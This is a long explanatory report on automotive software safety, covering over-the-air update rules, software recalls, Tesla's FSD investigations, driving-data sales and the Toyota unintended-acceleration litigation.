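Having engineers write less down, as a lawyer might suggest, would be dangerous for drivers and probably for the company too. In a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a fatal Toyota Camry crash, an expert for the injured driver and the dead passenger's family criticized Toyota for having no bug-tracking system. Toyota denied that software had caused the crash, but the jury found against it. A company can use a record with a thoughtful analysis and a reviewer's signature to show that it took care. If the record is missing, the other side can describe what the engineers did.

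The most damaging record is probably one where an engineer marks a bug as affecting safety and nobody replies. ISO 26262's rule that every anomaly must be closed or escalated also helps prevent this.

### Functions that arrive after the car

Abuelsamid wrote software for antilock brakes and stability control for 17 years, until 2007. In those years, according to *Vehicles Delivered with Unfinished Software Become the Norm, Requiring Scrutiny* (Abuelsamid, 2021), any software the company signed off was supposed to be good enough for the life of the car. By 2021, Ford, Volkswagen and Rivian were all selling electric cars with software that worked poorly or wasn't finished.

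These cases include both bugs and missing functions. The Rivian R1T pickup had a bug that sometimes locked the suspension in the wrong mode when the driver changed modes. It also did not yet have the hands-free driving that Rivian advertised, so the driver had to steer.

A missing function is usually safer than a faulty one, because it can't act at the wrong time. Volvo had both problems in June 2024, as Hrishikesh S (2024) reports for S&P Global Mobility. It recalled its small EX30 electric SUV over software that could black out the screen and trigger emergency braking at random. It also told buyers of the larger EX90 that their cars might arrive without up to ten features, four of them for safety or driver assistance, which an update would add later. An EX90 without one of its warnings protects its driver less than Volvo had promised, but an EX30 that brakes for no reason may cause a crash.

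A carmaker may postpone some functions, but not those the law requires in every new car, such as the rearview image in the United States or automatic emergency braking in the EU. A missing function is dangerous if the driver believes the car has it. Someone who has read about automatic braking in the brochure may follow the car ahead too closely, so the maker has to tell buyers plainly what the car can't do yet.

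Sometimes the missing software is a safety feature. When Ford began selling the Mustang Mach-E, the software for the emergency release switch in the front trunk wasn't ready, so a child who climbed in might not have been able to get out. Abuelsamid reports that Ford shipped the cars with a partition in the trunk to keep children from climbing in. That is a sound way to release unfinished software, because the partition removed the danger whether or not the update arrived.

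For comfort features, the remedy is mostly commercial. A buyer who paid for a function that never comes may have a claim for breach of contract or misleading advertising. By 2021, Tesla had been charging for "full self-driving" for five years while it remained in rough testing. Makers don't always say up front what an update adds or fixes. A Porsche notice to dealers about the 2024 and 2025 electric Macan lists "additional software optimizations" for various control units as the reason for an update, and leaves the overview of the changes to an appendix.

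## Who supervises updates and fleet data after the car is sold?

When a carmaker adds a missing function or fixes a known bug after the sale, it changes a car that has already passed whatever checks came before the sale. In Europe, Japan and China, a public authority supervises at least some of these changes before they reach customers. In the United States no authority does, and the government often learns of a bad update only when owners complain. How carmakers use the data that cars send back is mostly a matter for privacy regulators, who have no role in vehicle safety.

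### From the cars to the maker and back

Cars with a mobile connection send their makers error codes, records of speed and braking, and short video clips from some driver-assistance systems. Suppose data from 40 cars shows that automatic emergency braking came on under the same highway bridge. Engineers study the clips and find that the software mistook the bridge's shadow for an obstacle. They rewrite the faulty code or, if a neural network made the mistake, retrain it with added pictures of shadows.

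The engineers test the new version on recorded drives, in simulation and in company cars. Then they begin a staged rollout, sending it to a small group of customers' cars and watching the reports for a few days. If the reports show nothing alarming, they send it to a larger group, and eventually to the whole fleet. Many control units make updates safer by holding two copies of their software. The car writes the new version into the spare space while the old one keeps running, switches over when parked, and switches back if the new version doesn't start.

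The carmaker runs every step of this loop. ISO 21448 calls for it to keep looking for new hazards after the sale, but the standard is voluntary.

### What a small trial misses

Suppose an update causes a dangerous fault in one car in 10,000. If *n* cars take part in a trial, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Cars in the trial | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|
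| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

If an update causes a fault in one car in 10,000, a maker that tries it on 1,000 cars will miss the fault about nine times out of ten. If it then releases the update to a million cars, about 100 of them will fail. By the 3/T rule, with T counted in cars instead of hours, the maker would have to try the update on 30,000 cars to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

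Even 30,000 cars is optimistic, because it assumes that the maker will trace a single failure to the update, and one stalled car looks like any other breakdown. If engineers suspect the update only after three similar reports, they need about 63,000 cars for the same 95 percent chance. If, in addition, only one owner in ten reports the problem, they need about 630,000.

The trial cars also have to resemble the rest of the fleet. Makers often start with employees, who tend to live near the company and drive recent models. A September trial in California won't reveal a fault that appears only below −20 °C, however many cars take part, and a five-day trial won't reveal a fault that appears only after three weeks without a restart.

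Staged rollouts are better at limiting damage than at finding faults early. Suppose the maker with a million cars releases the update to 1,000, then another 10,000, then another 100,000. If it recognizes the problem only at the end of the third step, about 11 cars will have failed instead of 100. That is a good result for a music player, but 11 brake controller failures could mean several deaths, so a trial on customers' cars can't replace the verification that ISO 26262 calls for before release.

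### Rivian and the Jeep 4xe

A trial of ten cars would have exposed the Rivian fault of November 2023, because the build with the wrong security certificates failed in car after car. Rivian had put the version it meant to send through several rounds of beta testing, but then somebody sent a different file. A trial protects the fleet only if the fleet gets exactly the software that the trial cars had. Rivian stopped the rollout before most owners had the update, and the affected cars could still drive.

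One weekend in October 2025, Stellantis sent an update to Jeep's plug-in hybrid "4xe" models, and some of them then lost drive power, in a few cases at highway speed, according to their owners. Stellantis withdrew the update, told owners who hadn't installed it to ignore the prompt, and sent a correction within about a day. Press reports described the faulty file as an update for the telematics unit, which handles the car's mobile connection. If they were right, software on the infotainment side cut drive power, which is the kind of interference that engineers build partitions and gateways to prevent.

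A spare copy of the old software would not have helped these Jeep owners much, because the update installed normally and the trouble came later, while people were driving.

### UN R156: an audit of the update process

UN Regulation No. 156 is the main international rule on software updates. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. As with the cybersecurity regulation R155, the carmaker must first obtain a certificate for its management system, which is valid for at most three years. Examiners assess the carmaker's procedures for planning, testing, documenting and delivering updates.

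For every update, the maker must work out whether the change affects a function that an authority has approved. No vehicle regulation covers the order of songs in a playlist, so if an update changes only that, the maker records that conclusion and sends out the update. But steering assistance falls under regulation R79. If an update changes how strongly the steering assistant pulls the car back into its lane, the maker has to go back to the authority that approved the steering, which decides whether the approval can stand, needs an extension or has to be replaced.

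The maker assigns a software identification number to the software behind each approved function. The steering software has a number tied to R79, and the brake software has another tied to the braking regulation. A number changes when its approval does, so a playlist update changes none of them. After an update, an inspector can read the numbers through the car's diagnostic port and compare them with the approval documents. A maker that doesn't store the numbers in the car must declare which software versions belong to which approval.

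R156 also requires the car itself to check that an update is genuine, have enough battery power to finish, and return to the old version or a safe state if installation fails. The driver must be told beforehand what the update changes and how long it will take. The car must prevent driving during installation if that would be unsafe. In January 2019 a NIO electric SUV stood in traffic on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing for over an hour while it installed an update that the people inside had accepted.

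The weak point is that the maker decides which updates touch an approved function. The authority examines the procedure and can look at records, but it doesn't see the updates the maker classed as harmless. Careless classifications are easiest to make where programs share code. An engineer who speeds up the graphics library for games may not realize that the rearview image uses it too. The proposal to write identification numbers into 13 more UN regulations would make it clearer which software belongs to which approval, but somebody at the company would still have to notice that a change to shared code affects an approved function.

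### Japan, China and the United States

Since November 2020, companies have needed a permit from Japan's transport ministry to change a car's software remotely if a bad change could make the car violate the safety standards, so a map update doesn't need one. The ministry checks whether the company can manage updates and cybersecurity properly and whether the changed car still meets the standards.

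In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a notice tightening the rules for connected cars. Makers have to file updates with the ministry, and if an update changes a car's main technical parameters, such as those for safety or energy use, they must first get the product's approval changed. In the notice, the regulators also warned makers against using updates to hide defects. The mandatory standard GB 44496 adds technical requirements that resemble those of R156.

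In the United States a maker can send any update to any car without asking or telling anyone first. Tesla did this in 2018, after the magazine *Consumer Reports* found that the Model 3 needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour. Within days Tesla changed the antilock braking software remotely, and the magazine measured 133 feet. The change probably made the cars safer. A European maker would have had to check it against the braking approval first, but US law would not have required a review even if the new software had made the cars brake badly on ice.

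US law bars makers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling equipment that a car needs to meet a federal safety standard, so a maker couldn't legally send an update that removes the rearview image to free up memory. If a maker removes the image by mistake, it hasn't broken this rule, but the ordinary recall rules apply.

| | Before the maker sends an update | If the update corrects a safety defect |
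|---|---|---|
| UN R156 | The maker checks whether it affects an approved function; if so, the authority must agree | National or EU recall rules apply |
| Japan | A permit, if the change could affect compliance with safety standards | The maker notifies the transport ministry of a recall |
| China | Filing; a change of approval if the main parameters change | The maker files a recall plan with the market regulator |
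| United States | Nothing | The maker reports a recall to NHTSA and notifies owners |

Prior approval delays updates that fix safety defects. While an examiner reviews a brake correction, customers keep driving with the uncorrected brakes. An authority can shorten the delay by giving urgent fixes priority, but it can't remove it without giving up the check. The American system is faster, but it depends much more on what makers report after the fact.

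### Is a download a recall?

Some makers and many Tesla owners object to calling an over-the-air update a recall. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that doing so was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". The objection has some force, because "recall" suggests that owners must bring the car back, while many Tesla owners get the fix before they hear of the problem. In 2024, according to the Chinese news brief *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (网通社, 2026), Tesla corrected a fault in the tire pressure monitoring of about 700,000 cars by download before the formal recall notices went out. Owners also complain that headlines put a warning-light fix in the same category as a battery that catches fire. If the label embarrasses companies, some may hesitate to send fixes they would otherwise send at once.

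NHTSA holds that the word "recall" describes the defect. In a report to Congress on repair rates, it defines a recall event as a violation of the standards or a defect that "eluded quality control processes". The definition doesn't mention a visit to a garage. On this view, a brake controller that ignores the pedal is equally dangerous whether the fix is a new part or a software update, and the manufacturer has the same duty to inform the public.

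In October 2021, NHTSA wrote to Tesla to ask why it had not filed a recall for an update that helped Autopilot detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles at night. Tesla had sent out the update while NHTSA was investigating crashes in which Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA reminded the company that a maker has to file a recall whenever a download mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

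Safety advocates worry most about silent fixes. If a maker corrects a dangerous fault without telling anyone, nobody outside the company learns how long the fault existed, how many people it hurt or whether the correction works. Advocates made the same complaint about "secret warranties" long before cars could download updates, when makers repaired known defects only for owners who complained.

What appears in the public record also depends on the legal label. NHTSA's *Recalls* page describes an online search that lets owners look up a car by its identification number or license plate. The search shows only safety recalls not yet carried out on that car, and leaves out makers' customer service campaigns. Once the download is installed, a Tesla shows no open recalls, so a search for that car already gives the result that critics of the term "recall" want. The recall still appears in searches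 by model and year, but it would disappear from those too if the maker could class the download as an ordinary improvement.

The dispute is no longer mainly about Tesla. NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026) lists 20 makers, including Ford, General Motors, Honda and Mercedes-Benz, that remedied recalls wholly or partly by download between 2021 and 2025. NHTSA already counts these recalls separately in its charts. A friendlier name, such as "safety update", would do little harm if makers' duties stayed the same, but dropping those duties would remove the only federal supervision that updates get.

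### The recall summit of November 2026

NHTSA took up the question in early November 2026 at a summit called RecallsNext. Morrison, the agency's administrator, said there that NHTSA supervises recalls by download the same way as conventional ones but is looking for more flexibility in how makers notify owners, according to 网通社. The agency is asking for public comments by December 5, 2026.

The main problem discussed at the summit was that many owners never get a recalled car fixed. In 2025 NHTSA oversaw nearly 900 recalls covering more than 29 million vehicles. About four owners in ten gave inconvenience as a main reason for skipping the repair. A download removes most of that inconvenience, and Morrison said that remote fixes usually reach high completion rates. NHTSA officials had earlier told the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that a growing number of recalls could be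 fixed this way. The GAO also criticized NHTSA for not fully collecting the lessons of its work with others on repair rates.

Other measures are for cars that still need a mechanic. Morrison said that notices from state motor vehicle departments sometimes lead to two or three times as many repairs as the maker's notice alone. *NHTSA funding could help truck owners catch safety recalls sooner* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that, as a result, states were offered $1.5 million on November 5 to help more of them print recall information on registration renewals. Dealers and fleet operators can now check up to 100 vehicles for recalls in one search.

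Carmakers traditionally send recall notices by first-class mail, and Congress passed laws in 2012 and 2015 to modernize this. NHTSA proposed new rules in 2016 and again in the Federal Register (2025). A message on the car's screen would reach whoever is driving, including a recent buyer whose address the maker doesn't have. But drivers often dismiss on-screen messages, and when people share a car, one may close a message before the others see it. If a software fix has already installed itself, a letter is useful mainly for telling the owner what the car was doing before the repair.

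The summit also discussed self-driving cars, for which the notice rules make even less sense. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past stopped school buses. Waymo had already installed the correction, and it operated the cars itself, so there were no private owners to persuade. Passengers, other road users and school districts had more reason to want to know than the registered owner did, but the notice rules don't cover them.

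### Tesla's supervised driving software

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and follows a route through city streets, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla trains FSD's neural networks partly on video from customers' cars. FSD controls the car's movement as directly as control firmware does, but Tesla updates it as often as an app.

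The first FSD recalls concerned driving behavior more than malfunctions. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because a feature let them roll slowly through stop signs when no one seemed to be near, which was intended but illegal. Recall 23V-085, in February 2023, covered 362,758 cars. NHTSA had found that the software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, pass a stop sign without stopping fully, enter an intersection on a yellow light without enough caution, or respond too little to a change in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall, with a software download as the remedy. It knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related and of no injuries or deaths.

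In December 2023 Tesla sent a second download to about two million cars. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot, the simpler system, did too little to keep drivers attentive, so the update added more warnings and checks. Nearly every car could get it without a visit to a dealer, which counts as a success by the measure of the November summit. But in April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy had worked. Crashes had continued in updated cars, and owners had to switch on part of the remedy and could switch it off again. A completion rate counts the cars that have the new software, whether or not it has cured the defect.

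Two larger investigations concern FSD itself. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes how both began. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million cars after four collisions in poor visibility. In October 2025, it opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million cars after reports that FSD had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. The agency was then reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle. By December 2025, NHTSA had counted at least 80 traffic violations.

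In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall request, and expanded it to about 3.2 million cars. The agency was examining whether FSD detects when glare or fog has blinded its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time.

Tesla didn't comment when the October 2025 investigation became public, but Xinhua notes that the company updated the software that week. Such updates are the regulator's basic difficulty, because a defect investigation takes a year or more, and by the time the agency understands how one version behaves, the cars may be running another. Tesla can answer every finding by saying that the latest version is better, and it may be right. But nobody can tell from an unchanged version number whether a retrained network has lost an ability the old one had, and only Tesla sees the test results.

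Small trials are even less informative here, because the maker is looking for a change in the crash rate, not a fault that either appears or doesn't. Suppose the old version had one serious crash per million kilometers and the new one has two. Over ten million kilometers, the maker would expect 10 crashes with the old version and 20 with the new one. If it treats 16 or more crashes as a warning, it will catch the change about 84 percent of the time and raise a false alarm less than 5 percent of the time. A trial of 1,000 cars that each cover 50 kilometers a day with the system on would take 200 days to drive that far, while a release to 100,000 cars would take two. A maker that updates every few weeks can therefore learn whether a version is twice as dangerous only by giving it to a large share of its customers.

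Outsiders know much less. Since 2021, carmakers have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA if a driver-assistance system was on shortly beforehand. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found the three crashes in these reports but questioned how much the public can learn from the filings, because Tesla has them redacted. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) describes the same problem with a crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median in New Jersey and killed a man. If the published record doesn't distinguish Autopilot from FSD, nobody can use it to compare successive software versions.

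A system listed as "engaged" also didn't necessarily cause the crash. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't order recalls, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The redactions also hurt Tesla in such cases, because readers who can't see what the driver did will tend to blame the car.

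Driver supervision also complicates the legal question. Tesla argues that the driver is responsible and has to correct the system's mistakes. But under *Wheels*, the ruling on broken truck wheels, normal operation includes foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a driver will stop paying attention after 500 uneventful trips. Tesla's driverless taxis have no driver who could be held responsible. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition claiming that about 1,000 of them, running on automated software, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency had four reports, three of them social media posts from the petition, and knew of no crashes. It is still deciding whether to investigate.

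Type approval gives an authority more routine information about cars after they are sold. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible. The regulation requires makers to monitor how the system performs in customers' cars, report critical incidents quickly and give the authority a regular summary. An American regulator can demand the same information, but it must request it each time or issue a general order, as it did for crashes.

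### Driving scores and data sales

The connection that carries crash reports and video clips also carries records of ordinary driving, which are worth money to insurers. Vehicle safety law barely covers these records, because a wrong driving score puts no one in danger on the road.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, brought the leading case. General Motors (GM) presented Smart Driver, a feature of its OnStar connected services, as a way for customers to learn about their driving habits. In January 2025, the FTC alleged that GM had signed people up through a misleading process, collected their exact location as often as every three seconds, and sold location and driving data without their informed consent. Some of the data went to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for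 lenders and insurers. Insurers used those files to set prices or refuse cover.

A Chevrolet Bolt owner asked the data company LexisNexis for their file after their insurance went up 21 percent. The file listed 640 trips over six months, with start and end times, distances, hard braking and sharp acceleration. Such a file can't show why someone braked, so a driver who stops hard for a child who runs into the road gets the same mark as one who was looking at a phone.

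GM stopped sharing the data and ended Smart Driver in 2024. The FTC made its order final in January 2026, with no fine. For five years GM may not give location or driving behavior data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years it must get customers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. It must let customers obtain and delete their data, and turn off the collection of precise location where the car allows it.

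The order binds only GM. Other makers know how the FTC is likely to see similar conduct, but the United States has no general privacy law that covers them all. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets drivers see and dispute what a consumer reporting agency holds about them, but it doesn't cover a maker that keeps the data and uses it to price its own insurance. State laws provide some of the missing protection. In March 2025 California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly for demanding too much personal information from people who only wanted to opt out of the sale of their data.

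In the EU, general data protection law applies to every carmaker. A carmaker needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of the data it collects. Without one, it can't collect data for repairs and then sell it for insurance pricing. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also let owners of connected products, including cars, obtain the data their products generate and share it, for example with an independent garage.

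Privacy rules that let drivers turn off data sharing can affect safety monitoring. A driver who turns off all sharing to keep an insurer from learning about late-night trips may also stop sending the error codes that would reveal a bad brake update. If half the owners in a trial do this, the maker needs 60,000 cars to get reports from 30,000. Makers can avoid much of this loss by asking for consent to safety monitoring separately from consent to sell the data, and by collecting only the error code and software version when those are enough to find the fault.

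## How often do dangerous bugs still reach the road?

Dangerous software faults still reach American roads every month. In 2025 carmakers recalled cars that could lose steering assistance, cars that could lose drive power while moving, and cars whose brakes could lose power assistance because of an update. Recall records include only the faults that carmakers reported, so they don't show how many exist, and published counts of the recalls also differ.

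### How many recalls involve software?

NHTSA's annual report lists 997 recalls in 2025. Of these, 106 were for tires, child seats and other equipment, and the other 891 covered 29.3 million vehicles. Makers reported a safety defect in 649 of the vehicle recalls and a violation of a federal standard in the other 242. The report has no category for software, so others have counted software recalls themselves.

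The best-known counts come from Recall Masters, which helps dealers carry out recalls, and AutoSoftToday, a website that tracks software recalls. Recall Masters counted 119 software recalls in 2025, covering 8.19 million vehicles, according to Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026). AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls* counts 232, covering 17.86 million.

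Much of the gap comes from how each source defines a software recall. Recall Masters' "software and electronics" category includes cameras and control units that may have failed for reasons other than software. The company puts engine and transmission defects in a separate category, presumably even when the fix is new code. Its count also covers only passenger vehicles, light trucks and vans (Recall Masters, 2026).

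Todd Warren, an adviser to the automotive consultancy Envorso, compiled AutoSoftToday's count. In WardsAuto's *Software-Related Recalls and the Auto Industry's Ongoing Evolution* (2024), Warren defines a software recall as one whose description or corrective action mentions "software". This includes Toyota's 2009 recall over floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal, because part of the remedy was a program that checked whether the driver was pressing both pedals. Warren acknowledges that many of these recalls used software to fix a problem that software didn't cause.

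The count of 232 also has mistakes. It includes the same 413,151 Volvos twice because Volvo recalled them twice, and the article gives it as 15 percent of all recalls, when 232 is 23 percent of the 997 total. A few months later, AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026) lowered the 2025 figure to 202 recalls and 12.45 million vehicles without explanation.

The lower figure is still the best one to use, because anyone can check it. NHTSA's *Recalls Data* is a free file of every campaign since 1966, and a reader can search it for the word "software". The result measures recalls in which software was the cause or the cure:

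| Year | All recalls | Recalls that mention software | Share | Vehicles in those recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,094 | 110 | 10% | 5.3 million |
| 2022 | 1,051 | 120 | 11% | 10.3 million |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 154 | 15% | 6.3 million |
| 2024 | 1,073 | 186 | 17% | 14.9 million |
| 2025 | 997 | 202 | 20% | 12.5 million |

The share doubled in four years, but this doesn't show that carmakers' code got worse. Cars contain more software each year, and carmakers increasingly fix mechanical faults by updating software.

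### Mostly cameras and screens

Neither count splits a full year into software that moves the car and software that only shows something. The ten largest recalls on AutoSoftToday's list for 2025 give a rough idea:

| What could go wrong | Recalls | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| No rearview image | 6 | 3.68 million (3.26 million if the Volvos count once) |
| Blank instrument panel | 1 | 0.59 million |
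| Loss of power steering assistance | 1 | 0.38 million |
| Engine failure or a cracked fuel injector | 2 | 1.14 million |

Seven of the ten largest recalls concern displays, and only one concerns steering, brakes or airbags. The year's full list has 45 camera recalls. The ten largest are not a fair sample, though, because a display fault in a popular radio affects far more cars than a brake fault in one model.

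In the first quarter of 2026, 12 of the 39 software recalls fell under "electrical system", 11 under "back over prevention", which is mostly cameras, and three under engines. The other 13 covered only about 170,000 of the 7 million vehicles. These labels can mislead, because a count of recalls labeled "brakes" would leave out a Ford recall of 4.4 million trucks and SUVs whose trailer module could leave a trailer without working lights or brakes. That recall accounts for nearly all the vehicles under "electrical system".

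Display faults account for most of the cars in software recalls. Faults in control software cause fewer recalls, and usually smaller ones, but each failure is more dangerous. In 2017, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.25 million trucks because a software error could disable side airbags and seat belt tensioners. The error was linked to one death and two injuries.

### When the first fix fails

Some recalls are needed only because an earlier one didn't work. AutoSoftToday's *Announcing Rework Tracking* calls a recall "reworked" if the earlier remedy was ineffective or incomplete, or caused a new problem. In the first count for 2025, 31 of the 232 recalls (13 percent) were reworked. In the first quarter of 2026, five of 39 were, also 13 percent.

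About one software recall in eight corrects an earlier repair. That share isn't quite the chance that a fix will fail, because some of the 2025 fixes will turn out to be faulty later. The figures are also rough, since the article on 2025 lists 45 repeat recalls for Ford alone but only 31 for the whole industry.

Volvo recalled 413,151 cars in May 2025 over a camera problem. It had repaired nearly 93 percent of them when it found that the new software didn't solve the problem, and in December it recalled all of them again. Polestar, a sister brand, has recalled every Polestar 2 three times over the camera.

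Ford's fuel injector recalls failed for a different reason. The injectors in some Escape and Bronco Sport SUVs could crack and leak fuel, creating a fire risk. Ford issued five recalls between 2022 and 2025. The first three relied on software alone, and the fifth added new injectors. Software can't mend a cracked part, so the defect remained even if the new program worked perfectly.

A fix can also break a function that worked, or leave the original defect in place. An over-the-air update to the antilock brakes of Ford's Mustang Mach-E caused some cars to lose power brake assistance, and Ford recalled them in 2025. In 2019 Ford reprogrammed trucks that could suddenly shift down into first gear, but some received software without the correction.

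Many cars never get even the first fix. According to NHTSA, the average completion rate for vehicle recalls issued in 2024 was 73 percent.

### The mistakes that recur

Recalls of braking, steering, airbag and engine software since the 1990s show the same few kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong version or setting | GM sold cars with the airbag module still in "manufacturing mode" (recalled 2014) | Airbags don't deploy |
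| New hardware, old software | Volvo changed a hardware part, but the software lacked the code for it (2020) | Automatic emergency braking doesn't engage |
| Wrong reaction to a broken sensor | If a wheel speed sensor failed, GM's software could brake the wheel on the other side (2019) | The car brakes on one side at 41 to 60 mph |
| Backup that can't act | Ford installed a version that always read engine torque as zero (2022) | Checks against unintended acceleration do nothing |
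| Restart at a bad moment | Electrical noise from the brake pump reset Mitsubishi's brake computer (2018) | Wheels lock briefly during antilock braking |
| Overload | Heavy traffic on a shared network overwhelmed Honda's instrument panel (2020) | Speed, gear and rearview image disappear |

Few of these are coding mistakes like typing "or" instead of "and". In the first two rows, the programmers may have written what they intended, but the factory installed the wrong file or somebody changed a part without telling them. Even tests with full MC/DC coverage would catch neither problem. Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires companies to control versions and changes, but recall notices don't show whether the company followed it.

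The sensor, restart and backup failures are more worrying because they involve the software meant to keep the car safe after something else has broken. The most disputed case in the field, over the throttle software in Toyotas, centered on the same weakness.

### Toyota and unintended acceleration

In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Toyota replaced the cable in the 2002 Camry with sensors, a small motor and software. Over the following years, owners of Toyotas and other cars complained of unintended acceleration.

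Toyota and NHTSA traced some of the crashes to two mechanical defects: floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal, and some pedals that could stick. By 2011, Toyota had recalled nearly eight million US vehicles for these defects (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019). It also faced penalties, none of them over software. It paid $48.8 million in civil penalties over the timing of its recalls, and in 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal case over misleading the public about the mats and pedals.

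Members of Congress still wanted to know whether electronics could be responsible for some of the crashes, and NHTSA asked NASA to find out.

#### What NASA did

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) began with owners' complaints and examined the 2005 Camry in most detail. Of the 426,911 complaints NHTSA received about all makes between 2000 and 2010, 9,698 described unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those involved Toyotas. These complaints didn't rise consistently when a model got the electronic throttle, but they did rise after publicity.

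The engineers then examined more than 280,000 lines of code with automated tools, modeled the main throttle functions, and tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. They exposed the cars to electromagnetic interference well above the levels used for certification. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

NASA engineers investigating unintended acceleration in Toyota cars identified two hypothetical ways for the electronics to open the throttle wide without recording a fault. The first required two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors at the right time. In one pedal, the engineers found a tin whisker, a hair of metal that had grown between two contacts, which could cause one of these faults. They found no sign in warranty records that the full combination was happening on the road. The second was a software malfunction in the main processor that the second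 processor did not detect. They searched the code for a way this could happen and found none.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, left out that caution when he announced that "the verdict is in" and that the electronics were not to blame.

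#### *Bookout v. Toyota*

In 2007 a 76-year-old woman left an Oklahoma freeway in a 2005 Camry, sped down the ramp and crashed. She was seriously injured and her passenger died (*Embedded Expert*, 2013). Several hundred lawsuits alleged that Toyotas accelerated by themselves, but the one over this crash was the first in which a jury heard extensive testimony from experts on the code, according to *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013).

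One of them was Michael Barr, a software engineer whose team had spent about 18 months reviewing Toyota's source code in a secure room. Barr's argument in the trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, concerned one of the 24 programs, or tasks, that ran side by side on the engine computer. This task, called Task X in the court documents, calculated how far to open the throttle and also contained all five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had described.

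The alleged failure had several steps:

1. Something corrupts the computer's memory, either a software bug or an electrical disturbance.
2. The corruption changes one bit in the list of tasks that the operating system runs, and Task X stops.
3. Another task keeps driving the throttle motor, using the last command from Task X or a corrupted one. The accelerator pedal has no effect.
4. The watchdog timer, which should restart the computer after such a failure, doesn't notice that Task X has stopped.
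5. A second chip notices only when the driver's foot on the brake changes position.

Testers deliberately stopped software tasks in real cars. In one test, they stopped Task X while the car was accelerating to a set speed of 68 mph. The car kept accelerating for 30 seconds, passing 90 mph, and no fail-safe activated.

Barr also argued that NASA had worked with wrong information. NASA believed that the main chip's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but it couldn't. NASA thought the software kept second copies of all its critical variables, but the throttle command had none. Toyota had said that the stack, where programs keep temporary data, was at most 41 percent full. Barr calculated 94 percent, not counting functions that call themselves, which can use more. An overflow could overwrite the operating system's data next to the stack. Neither NASA nor Toyota had received the code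 for the second chip, which Toyota bought from its supplier Denso.

If these claims are right, NASA's search was less complete than it appeared. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of NHTSA, had already complained that outsiders had little way to check how the agencies reached their conclusions.

The evidence on the crash itself was weaker than the evidence on the code. Barr couldn't identify the defect with certainty, because restarting the engine cleared any trace. He argued only that the death of Task X was more likely than the other explanations, and his argument was supported by inspectors having found no mechanical fault and no trapped floor mat. Koopman (2014), who also testified for the victims, lists 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the driver was braking against an open throttle.

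But the theory works only if several things happen together. If Task X dies while the driver's foot is off the brake, pressing the brake makes the second chip close the throttle within about a fifth of a second. So the driver must already have been braking when the task died, and must never have fully released the pedal afterward. Because drivers normally release the accelerator to brake, the same corruption probably also had to open the throttle. Barr thought that one event could do both, and that drivers who pump the brakes often don't release the pedal fully. Each step is possible, but nobody showed that the whole sequence happened in this car.

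#### The verdict and Toyota's position

On October 24, 2013, the jury found against Toyota and awarded $1.5 million in compensation for each victim. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), which allowed it to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled before it could do so. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that the victims' lawyer, who was not a neutral observer, thought the jurors were ready to punish the company.

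Toyota has always denied that its software caused the crash. At trial it argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, and its technical expert described layers of protection against a software fault. It could also cite NASA's conclusion. In 2012, one of its engineers had conceded that all automotive software has bugs, and said the question was whether a bug was "an important material bug". Carmakers reason in much the same way when they release software with known bugs.

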